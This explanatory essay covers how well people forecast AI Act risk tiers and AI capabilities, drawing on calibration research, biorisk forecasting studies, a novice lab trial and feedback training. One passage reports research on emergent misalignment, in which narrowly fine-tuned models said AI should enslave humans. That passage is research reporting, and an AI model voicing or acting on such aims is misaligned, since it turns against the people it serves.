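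Estimating a system's danger well is of limited use in forecasting most tiers, because the legislator has already assessed the danger of whole classes of systems. For example, the Act doesn't cover AI for military use, so someone who forecasts a high tier for a targeting system because it could kill people will be wrong, even though the system is dangerous. But Gasiola and colleagues point out that the exception for systems on the list of sensitive uses calls for assessing the concrete probability of significant harm to individuals. For these systems, misjudging the danger can lead directly to forecasting the wrong tier.

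The compliance officer can find out which mistake she tends to make by rating how harmful she thinks each system is, from 0 to 10, when she forecasts its tier. After 50 scenarios, she can review the forecasts she got wrong. If most were for systems she rated very harmful and placed in too high a tier, she has probably been forecasting how dangerous the systems are instead of how the law classifies them. A colleague who knows the technology can also rate the harm independently. If their ratings agree but the officer still gets tiers wrong, she needs to study the law. If their ratings differ widely, she may need to learn more about how the systems work and fail.

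Reading the text of the Act may not be enough to judge risk accurately. The Delft participants missed about a third of the clear cases even though they had just reread the relevant articles. In the company study, links to the legal text were the least effective form of help, while definitions and worked examples were the most popular.

### No evidence yet on calibration for AI tiers

Hanif and colleagues recorded which tier people chose but not how sure they were, so their experiment measures accuracy, not calibration. People who were right about 65% of the time could have felt 65% sure or 90% sure. Schnitzer and colleagues asked the people they had observed whether they felt confident using the questionnaire by themselves, and half agreed. But this was a general impression after the session, which can't be matched with right and wrong answers.

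No published study appears to have asked people for probabilities over the risk tiers of AI systems, though researchers have collected expert forecasts of how AI models will do in tests. Such a study could use the 339 scenarios that Davvetas and colleagues published, once legal experts had checked the labels. Compliance staff would read each scenario and give a percentage for each tier. For now, the best evidence on calibration comes from other professions.

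### Weather forecasters

In 1906, W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, reported the results of 1,951 weather predictions that he had weighted by confidence. Those he considered "almost certain" came true 98.5% of the time, those of "normal probability" 93.8%, and the "doubtful" ones 78.7%. He could clearly tell safer predictions from riskier ones. But few readers would have guessed that his "doubtful" forecasts were right almost four times out of five, which is a good argument for using percentages instead of words.

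Forecasters were not well calibrated just because they used percentages. In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City gave probabilities of rain or snow in 1,095 twelve-hour forecasts. Their probabilities were too high across most of the range.

By the late 1960s the record was much better. The US Weather Bureau collected rain forecasts from sites across the country between April 1967 and March 1968, and each of its published calibration curves used more than 16,800 forecasts. Stated probabilities differed from observed frequencies by an average of 3 percentage points for the first period after the forecast and 5 points for the third. The forecasters also used high probabilities less often for the later periods, when they had less reason to be sure. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) drew on operational and experimental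 programmes in the United States and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures.

Even these results depend on a clear definition of the event. In Hartford, Connecticut, forecasters made about 6,100 rain forecasts over a year, for periods of six or twelve hours. It wasn't clear whether they meant to count a trace of rain, which is less than a hundredth of an inch. If traces counted, the six-hour forecasts were very well calibrated, but the twelve-hour forecasts were too low. If traces didn't count, the twelve-hour forecasts were very well calibrated, but the six-hour forecasts were too high.

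The officer faces the same problem whenever the boundary of a tier is unclear. A CV parser that is exempt from the high-risk category but still needs documentation and registration is like a trace of rain, because it could be counted either way. If her log includes many such systems, how they are counted could make her look cautious or careless.

### Physicians

Doctors also judge probabilities every day, but often do worse. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981, reprinted 2009), Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead studied physicians treating patients with possible pneumonia at an outpatient clinic. The physicians overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they were sensitive to how informative the presence or absence of different symptoms was, and they appeared to correctly use information about how common the disease was.

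These physicians were therefore worse at calibration than at telling patients apart. Poor calibration is easier to correct, because a clinic that knows its doctors' estimates run high can lower them. A firm could do the same with the forecasts of a compliance officer who consistently overestimated the chance that systems would be classified as high-risk but still ranked the riskier systems first.

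In a more recent study with a similar result, Daniel Morgan and colleagues gave four written scenarios to 553 physicians, nurses and physician assistants in eight US states and asked how likely each patient was to have a particular disease. The respondents overestimated the likelihood, according to a report in the medical press, the limbic's *Doctors overestimate disease likelihood in common clinical scenarios*. Morgan's team suggests that poor knowledge of disease prevalence may contribute, and warns that the errors could lead to unnecessary tests and treatment. The task resembles a tier forecast more closely than the one in the clinic study does, because the respondents had only a short description to work from. But the finding may not extend to clinical practice, since people who overestimate on paper may do better when they can examine a real patient.

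Experience improves some risk estimates but not others. Fifty-six paediatricians at different stages of training estimated the chances that 392 chest X-rays would show pneumonia and that 595 throat cultures would be positive. The actual rates were similar, at 28.6% and 32.9%. For X-rays, doctors with more training were better calibrated and better at separating patients with positive X-rays from those with negative ones. The improvement was greatest for patients whose X-rays were positive. For throat cultures, the researchers found no regular improvement with training. A lawyer's years of practice in data protection may likewise be a poor guide to how well she forecasts tiers for medical devices.

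Unaided judgements are inaccurate partly because the probability people give one possibility depends on which others are named. Physicians considering a case gave gastroenteritis an average probability of 31% when they saw a short list of diagnoses, but 16% when the list named more of the alternatives. The longer list probably reminded them of diseases they had overlooked. The officer can expect to make a similar error if she asks herself only whether a tool is high-risk. To avoid this, she can list every tier, and every exception that might apply, before she estimates any probability.

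People also struggle to judge how likely an outcome is when it needs several things to be true. Discover's *What Happens When Medical Physicians Miscalculate Probabilities* describes research in which 78.1% of 215 physicians rated a combination of two outcomes as more likely than at least one of them alone, which is impossible. Physicians asked to estimate the separate probabilities first still made this mistake 70% of the time.

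High-risk status under the AI Act often depends on this kind of combination. For the applicant-ranking tool, the Act must apply, the software must meet the definition of an AI system, its use must be on the list, and no exception can apply. If the officer is 90% sure of each condition, assuming that the earlier ones hold, the probability of all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. She could easily write 90% as her overall estimate because every step seems likely. The physicians' results suggest that thinking about each step separately won't prevent this error unless she also multiplies the probabilities. For AI in a regulated product, she would then have to add the chance that the system is high-risk by the other route, through product-safety law.

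### Why weather forecasters do better

The contrast extends beyond doctors. Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), a blog post, reproduces the summary of a 1981 review for the US Office of Naval Research. The review found that weather forecasters were quite well calibrated, while people in most other experiments were overconfident, and more so on harder tasks. Some of that pattern may come from how researchers choose and analyse questions, but the officer still has reason to distrust her confidence most on hard cases like the truck driver's alarm, where even the Delft participants who knew the law disagreed.

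Weather forecasters have the obvious advantage of making many similar forecasts. A single Weather Bureau curve is based on more than 16,000 forecasts, while a compliance officer might classify 20 systems a year. Murphy attributed the good results of the late 1960s partly to forecasters' years of experience with probabilities. He also noted that these forecasts were made on the job, whereas some of the earlier data came from experiments or from events for which forecasters don't usually give probabilities.

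They also find out quickly whether they were right. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews the mathematical conditions under which a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent should expect to be calibrated. She can always expect it if she learns the outcome of each event before forecasting the next. Without those outcomes, she can expect it over a set of similar events only if she considers them independent.

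Forecasts of risk tiers often fail the second condition, since one disputed phrase in the Act can decide the tiers of ten recruitment tools at once. If the officer has to wait for a court to decide what the phrase means, she may make the same error on all ten tools, whereas learning the answer for the first would let her correct the other nine.

Doctors are in between, because they learn what happened to only some of their patients. Christensen-Szalanski found in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* that physicians were more likely to order an X-ray when they thought pneumonia more probable, so they would see fewer results for the patients they had thought healthy. The officer has the same problem if she asks a lawyer only about systems she suspects are high-risk, since nobody will check the ones she puts in the lowest tier. But these missing results can't fully explain why physicians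 overestimate the probability of pneumonia, because the X-rays they do order should show them that their high estimates are too high.

Another explanation is that missing a case does more harm than a false alarm. Overlooking pneumonia can kill a patient, while wrongly suspecting it usually leads only to an unnecessary X-ray. Weather forecasters feel a milder version of this pressure, because people rarely complain about carrying an umbrella on a dry day but do complain about getting wet without one. This may be why the Salt Lake City probabilities were too high.

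Forecasters should record the probability they believe, even when a mistake would be expensive enough to justify acting on a small one. Suppose a legal review costs €3,000, and launching a product under too low a tier would cost the firm €60,000. If a review always catches the mistake, it is worth paying for when the chance of a mistake exceeds 3,000/60,000, or 5%. An officer who thinks there is a 10% chance that a tool is high-risk should therefore write 10% and still call the lawyer. If she writes 40% to be safe, she will look badly calibrated in her log, and a manager who applies the firm's own safety margin will be adding caution to a figure that already includes it.

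People also differ in how much probability they need before they act. Most of the physicians in Christensen-Szalanski's research seemed to have a threshold above which they treated a patient as having pneumonia, but the threshold varied greatly among them. Similar variation could account for some of the disagreement in the Delft experiment. If two people both think a system has a 40% chance of being high-risk, but one applies the label above 30% and the other above 60%, they will choose different tiers. The experiment recorded only participants' choices, so it can't distinguish a difference in caution from a difference in belief.

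A compliance officer who would be blamed for a missed duty has a reason to forecast too high a tier, while a product manager whose launch depends on a low tier has a reason to forecast too low. The ethics experts' answers suggest that professional concern about harm can also push forecasts up. A firm that pools forecasts should therefore calculate each person's average signed error separately, so that opposite biases don't cancel out.

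## Expert forecasts of AI safety tests, compared with the results

Researchers have asked experts to forecast results on the kinds of tests that AI developers use to set risk tiers. Two such studies by the Forecasting Research Institute deal with biological risk. In one, most experts thought that language models wouldn't reach a certain test score until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 reached it within months. In the other, most forecasters overestimated how much language models would help novices in a laboratory.

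### A virology test

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with good forecasting records about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated the risk at 0.3% a year. The researchers then described capabilities that language models might soon have and asked how each would change the risk. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% in the scenario where a model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

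The test has 322 questions about diagnosing and fixing problems in laboratory experiments. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test, gave portions of it to three dozen leading experts, who averaged 22%.

The median respondent didn't expect a model to match the top team until after 2030. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that o3 had already done so by April 2025. Models had probably also gained a second ability on the list, answering long questions about how to create biological threats.

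Events have shown how accurate the forecast of the date was, but they can hardly show which estimate of epidemic risk is right. If one forecaster gives a 0.3% chance of such an epidemic in 2028 and another gives 1.5%, a year without one would fit both estimates. Even over a century, those annual rates would produce an average of only 0.3 and 1.5 epidemics, respectively.

When the institute surveyed another panel later in 2025, after o3 had met the condition, the median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, not the 1.5% that the first panel had forecast if the condition were met. The later survey even used a slightly broader definition, which included outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. Some of the second panel may not have heard about o3's score, and others may have thought it mattered less than the first panel had assumed. Experts' estimates of the risk if something happens may therefore be a poor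 guide to what they believe once it has happened.

The estimates also depended on safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. The median estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's refusals) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. An estimate of this risk, like a forecast of a developer's tier, means little unless the forecaster specifies which safeguards are in place.

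### Novices in a laboratory

The second study compared forecasts with the results of a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. In summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

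The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone first had a four-hour lesson in using language models. Participants got no instructions for the experiments, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

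Five people in the internet group completed all three core tasks, compared with four in the group with language models.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the median forecasts that 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists made before learning the results. The table also includes the rates the trial's designers assumed when deciding how many people to recruit. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

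| | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Chance is unlikely to explain why the forecasts for the group with language models were too high. If 27% of novices with language models could complete the tasks, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer successes about once in a million trials. At the superforecasters' forecast of 16%, this would happen about 0.4% of the time. The forecast for the internet group was less clearly wrong. If the true rate were 12%, a group of 76 would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

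The trial is much weaker evidence about how much the models changed a novice's chances. So few people finished that the true ratio between the two groups could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, a range that includes the doubling most forecasters expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped a little. In the group with language models, 69% of people grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, and estimated that language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing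 how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The forecasters were therefore clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed with a model's help, but they may have been only moderately wrong about how much the model helped.

### Superforecasters and virologists

Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, and virologists were furthest away. But virologists seem to have predicted the effect of the models better. They expected language models to raise the success rate by about a third, while superforecasters expected it to double. The combined estimate was 1.4 times the rate without the models. Dividing one median by another is a rough method, but it shows that the virologists' main mistake was to overestimate novices in general. They may have forgotten how hard laboratory work was to learn after doing it for years.

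The differences between the groups are also statistically weak, and none meets the usual standard of p < 0.05. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else and found p-values of 0.065 for the group with language models and 0.179 for the internet group. Their comparison of superforecasters with all the experts gave p-values of 0.239 and 0.727.

Another comparison gives the ranking a little more support. The researchers scored each person on 12 questions with known answers, and the top 15 included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If the groups had been equally good, a top 15 without any of the 17 virologists would occur about 1.5% of the time. However, the researchers call the cut-off arbitrary, and all these forecasts come from one study.

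The trial designers' planning assumptions were further from the results than the median forecast was, even though the designers had consulted experts and run pilot tests. They also thought growing cells would be difficult, because researchers traditionally learn it from a mentor, but it turned out easier than they expected.

### Revisions after the reveal

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered a second one, in which they learned the trial's results. They again estimated the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

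Most of the forecasters didn't lower their estimates after such a large miss, which may have been reasonable. The question also covered accidental releases, such as leaks from laboratories, so someone who mainly feared an accident among trained scientists learned little from a trial of novices. The trial also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

The forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk were also much closer together in the second survey. Parry and colleagues suggest that the trial's results and the chance to see one another's forecasts produced this consensus, but it's unclear from the survey how much each contributed. If people only moved toward the group's view, their agreement isn't evidence that the new estimates are better.

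The 15 most accurate forecasters gave lower estimates of outbreak risk than the full panel, with a median of 0.18% before the reveal and 0.10% after it. Their accuracy adds little credibility to these estimates, because in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began in 2022, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks.

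The panel also predicted the results of a repeat trial, with a median forecast for the success rate of the group with language models of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer models, and a trial of the same size would be a poor test of these forecasts. If the true rate were 7%, chance alone could easily produce between one and ten successes among 77 people, or 1% to 13%, so a result of 11% would fit either forecast.

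### Why the errors ran in opposite directions

Experts underestimated how well language models would do on the virology test, while forecasters overestimated how much the models would help in the laboratory. One likely reason is that a model's score measures what it can do alone, while the trial measured what a novice could do with it. Scale AI had novices take the Virology Capabilities Test with the help of language models. They scored 28%, the Hindustan Times reports, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% by themselves. People evidently don't make full use of what a model can do, though these figures could exaggerate the shortfall because the novices may have used weaker models.

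Hong and colleagues offer several explanations for this loss. Experts write the test's questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. Some laboratory skills are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Participants might have done better with more training in using the models, although those who used them most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

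But the models also often gave participants bad advice, including wrong DNA sequences and the wrong materials. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reach a similar conclusion from the participants' transcripts and argue that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier.

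The panel's 7% forecast for 2026 is reasonable if novices failed mainly because they lacked practical skill, since better text won't help them much. It could be far too low if they failed mainly because of wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice than the models in the trial, including the right DNA fragments where an earlier model had chosen the wrong ones. That supports a higher forecast, but nobody has yet published a laboratory trial of novices using these models.

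Forecasters may have overestimated partly because a participant had to complete three tasks, and small errors about each one multiply. Suppose a forecaster thinks a novice with a language model has a 65% chance at each task, assuming success at the earlier ones. The chance of completing all three is then 27%, the same as the median forecast. A 37% chance at each task gives 5%, which is about what happened. Like the physicians who misjudged combinations of outcomes, a forecaster could judge each step sensibly and still overestimate the chance of completing all three.

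The apparent underestimate on the virology test may also partly reflect which forecasting errors can be detected early. A forecast of "after 2030" can prove too late in 2025, but nobody can show that it was too early until the 2030s. Of the thirteen capabilities in the first study, those that arrived sooner than experts expected are already known, while any that arrive later than expected won't be known for years. Two early arrivals therefore don't show that experts' forecasts were too late for all thirteen.

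The studies also used different panels. The first panel forecast when a model would reach a given level of performance, and the second forecast people's success rates. The second panel made its forecasts after o3's score had become public, which may have raised some members' expectations. Nobody has shown that the same person tends to make both errors, so a compliance officer shouldn't simply raise her forecasts of test scores and lower her forecasts of practical help.

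### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Other panels have also underestimated how fast AI systems would improve at standard tests. In the 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. On four questions about AI performance, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

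The largest surprise was that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, for log scores of 3.8 and 2.5 (lower is better).

Superforecasters therefore did worse than experts on the AI questions in the tournament but better on the laboratory trial, and their forecasts were lower in both cases. Someone who always expected less from AI than other people did would have the same record, so it isn't clear that superforecasters are especially good at predicting AI tests. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming the current trend would continue.

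The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed experts and superforecasters every month since 2025. Late that year, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

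The experts expected too little, but the apparent error of several years comes from a difference of about three problems, too few to measure how far off they were. A reader's comment on the post points out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while a score of 14% means about two. The four best earlier models had each solved only one problem, but together they had solved three different ones.

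A later LEAP survey asked about METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time. Length is measured by how long a human expert would need. In spring 2026 the best figure was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, and superforecasters predicted 3.5. While the survey was still open, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

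It is too early to call this forecast a miss, because the question is about the best result by the end of December. But the forecast left little room for progress over the remaining seven months. A record score can only stay the same or rise during the year, so an early result that nearly reaches the forecast is a sign that the forecast was too low.

### Forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels

The closest match to a true tier forecast is a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 421 people predicted various measures of AI for the end of 2025. Four questions asked whether OpenAI would report a higher risk level for its models in a given area. At the time, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The questions specified the level before safeguards, so a developer's steps to reduce the risk would not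 complicate the scoring.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the median forecasts and the outcomes. The last column shows the yes-or-no version of the Brier score, where lower is better.

| Area | Change | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
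| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to High | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | Cancelled | – |

The well-informed crowd averaged 0.26 over the three scored questions, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by writing 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge calibration, and they aren't independent, since rapid progress in AI would push all the levels up together.

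Even that conclusion depends on one disputed outcome. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, removing persuasion and changing how it assessed biological and chemical risk. In *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025), an update published that May, the survey's organisers therefore expected the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to end without an answer. But by the end of the year, the question had been answered "yes". If the organisers had cancelled it, the average Brier score would have been 0.14, much better than guessing. This is a good reason to decide, before the classification is revealed, what will happen to a forecast if the classification scheme changes.

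Epoch AI thinks respondents got this question wrong mainly because they underestimated how much models would help non-experts. Under the old framework, a model could reach High if it enabled anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a threat. Epoch AI judges GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, to have seemingly met that condition.

The laboratory trial complicates this explanation, because models from mid-2025 didn't significantly increase the number of novices who completed the core tasks. GPT-5.2 came later and could be more useful, but the trial gives little reason to think that the respondents had badly misjudged the models of the time. They may have misjudged the classifier instead. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific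 background to develop biological weapons.

A company that raises a tier when it can't rule out a danger will often raise it before anyone has demonstrated the danger. A forecaster who expects the company to wait for proof will predict too low a tier, even if she is right about what the model can do. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents also overestimated OpenAI's incentive to play down increases in risk. Both mistakes are about how the company applies its scheme, so knowing more biology wouldn't correct them.

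The same respondents forecast benchmark scores much more accurately. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They predicted 62% on a cybersecurity test where the best model reached 82%, and 88% on a programming test where the best model reached 80.9%. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. So experts do not all underestimate AI progress, and a panel's accuracy may depend heavily on who joins it.

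The survey also provides some evidence on calibration. On seven questions about benchmarks, company revenue and public opinion, respondents could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 77% of the 906 ranges contained it, which is close to perfect calibration, but the rate varied widely between questions. It was 87% for the programming test and only 58% for the revenue of the main AI companies. Because everyone was predicting the same seven outcomes, one surprise could make most respondents wrong at once.

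### Predictions without probabilities

Some well-known cases of experts being surprised are weaker evidence than these surveys. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported an effect called emergent misalignment. They gave language models extra training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and the models began to behave badly in unrelated conversations. For example, some said that AI should enslave humans.

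Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the team had run "a little survey" asking people to predict the result without being told it, and they didn't expect it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up by other researchers, calls the effect highly unexpected and says this shows an alarming gap in people's understanding of how models behave.

Asking respondents before revealing the results protected their answers from hindsight bias. But neither account gives probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether the respondents thought the effect had a 30% chance or a 1% chance. Researchers are also more likely to run such a survey when their result is surprising, so a collection of these surveys would make experts look worse at predicting experiments than they are.

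Later work also suggests that the respondents' doubts were less mistaken than they first appeared. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 openly available models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both from families of very large models. Stopping the extra training earlier usually prevented the effect. A prediction of "no" for every model would have been right for ten of the 12. The surprising finding was that the effect could occur at all, which is a separate question from how common it is.

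Where experts do give probabilities, the outcome can be years away. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts estimated the chances of catastrophic harm by 2030, so nobody can score their answers yet.

Developers' warnings usually contain no probability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said Astra was its first model at that level.

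OpenAI's August statement can't be scored as a forecast because it gave no probability. A company could say that it "cannot rule out" an outcome with a 5% chance or a 90% chance, and the statement would have been just as accurate if Astra had stayed below the threshold. Since Astra reached it, a forecast of 90% would have received a Brier score of 0.01, and a forecast of 5% would have received 0.90.

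It may still have been a sensible precaution, since a developer that waited until it was 90% sure of a dangerous capability would introduce safeguards too late. But OpenAI could have both tightened its controls and recorded a probability, like the compliance officer who calls a lawyer over a 10% risk. OpenAI also decides the classification, so forecasts from people outside that process would test judgement better.

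Outside forecasters had 25 days between the two announcements to write down their own probabilities. To do this well, they would have needed to know how often OpenAI's "cannot rule out" leads to the higher tier, and Astra is only one case from which to estimate that.

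## Whether feedback improves calibration

A reveal can improve later forecasts in several ways. If the compliance officer finds that only 70% of her 90% forecasts come true, she can lower her stated confidence in general. If most of her misses are one tier too low, she can move some probability to the higher tiers. And if the help desk explains that background checks with risk labels count as recruitment, she can apply that rule to the next such tool.

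These lessons need different information. Outcome feedback, as psychologists call it, is the right answer to a single question. Performance feedback summarises how accurate someone's past answers were, and environmental feedback explains the subject itself. An officer who looks up the tier after each forecast gets outcome feedback, plus some environmental feedback if she reads the reasoning behind the classification. She gets performance feedback only when she scores the forecasts in her log.

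### Which feedback works

In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) studied 84 students who knew little about art history. The students looked at 100 slides of artworks and estimated the probability that each came from the later of two periods. One group then received a calibration graph of their own answers and a few minutes of personal advice. Another heard a 30-minute lecture on the art of each period, and a third did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides.

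| Group | Right, hard slides | Overconfidence, hard slides | Right, easy slides | Overconfidence, easy slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration graph | 56% → 58% | 19 → 11 points | 73% → 75% | 4 → −2 points |
| Lecture | 57% → 71% | 18 → 18 points | 74% → 81% | 4 → 11 points |
| Unrelated task | 58% → 60% | 19 → 17 points | 75% → 79% | 5 → 2 points |

The graph lowered people's confidence without making them noticeably better at dating art. The lecture made them more accurate, but on the easy slides their confidence rose faster than their accuracy. A compliance officer who takes a course on the AI Act can likewise expect to be right more often, but she may overestimate how much she has learned. The course could still be the better choice, because on the hard slides only the lecture improved the Brier score by significantly more than the unrelated task did.

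Outcome feedback alone has had mixed results. Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, asked people for 55 forecasts about football games in each of four sessions, with feedback before each of the last three. Telling people the results had very little effect. Feedback on calibration improved calibration and reduced the tendency to set probabilities too high, which resembles a tendency to over-classify. All of the improvement came between the second and third sessions.

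Benson and Önkal also gave some people feedback on their resolution, or how well they separated likely events from unlikely ones. This worked little better than outcome feedback. A forecaster who gets a poor resolution score learns that she can't tell two tools apart, but not what to look for.

In *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices* (1995), by contrast, calibration improved even with simple outcome feedback. Forecasters' skill improved only if they received performance feedback or saw the outcomes in the same format as their forecasts. The officer can easily copy that format by writing 100% under the right tier and 0% under the others, directly below her own probabilities.

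Outcome feedback may help most when someone is confident because of a mistaken belief. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), some participants learned immediately after each answer whether it was right. Without this feedback, accuracy fell as confidence rose, and participants' most confident answers were right less often than chance. With feedback, confident answers were more often right. Average confidence was almost the same in both groups, so feedback mainly changed which answers people felt sure about. An engineer who applies the wrong definition of "safety component" could benefit in the same way from seeing the actual classifications of a few deployments.

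### Intensive training and short courses

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports the best-known training experiment. Participants answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions, giving a probability for each answer. After every session they received a calibration graph and several scores, which an experimenter discussed with them for five to ten minutes. Although they never learned the answers to individual questions, their calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement followed the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions had the same pattern.

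One good review of a long log may therefore help more than many small reviews. But about a third of the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before the training began, so some people at a firm may not need the training.

Attempts to automate this training have been less successful. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) ran two experiments, with 610 and 871 people, who chose the larger of two urban areas and stated their confidence. One group saw whether each answer was right. Another also received a score for each answer and, after each block of questions, a summary of their overconfidence or underconfidence. Neither group's calibration improved. This might differ from the 1980 result because participants couldn't discuss their results with an experimenter.

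Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice report a more encouraging result in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*. They studied 153 business students who each made 52 football forecasts over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging version of their training modestly reduced overconfidence. They call the study exploratory and used statistical matching to compare students, so it is weaker evidence than Martin and Mandel's larger experiments.

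The Good Judgment Project tested a short training course during four yearly forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies, each with 100 to 150 questions on world events. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that volunteers randomly assigned to the training, which took less than an hour, had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than the control group's. The same improvement would lower the officer's score on 20 scenarios from 0.205 to between about 0.18 and 0.19.

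The course taught people to reason about probability, for example by starting from how often similar events happen. Some of the gain may therefore come from better forecasts of individual events rather than better-calibrated confidence. Chang and colleagues leave it to later research to find out which parts of the course helped. For risk tiers, the equivalent advice is to ask how often similar tools are classified as high-risk before considering what is unusual about this one.

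A trial with professionals suggests that some training only makes people less sure of their answers. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial course. The analysts judged whether statements about city populations were true. They also gave population ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right figure.

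Before the course, participants' ranges were far too narrow, while their confidence about the statements was too low. Afterwards, their ranges were better calibrated, but they were even more underconfident about the statements. Average overconfidence across both tasks fell from 21 points to 1, but the final figure is so low only because underconfidence about the statements offset the remaining overconfidence in the ranges. The study had no untrained comparison group, but practice alone doesn't obviously explain why one task improved and the other got worse.

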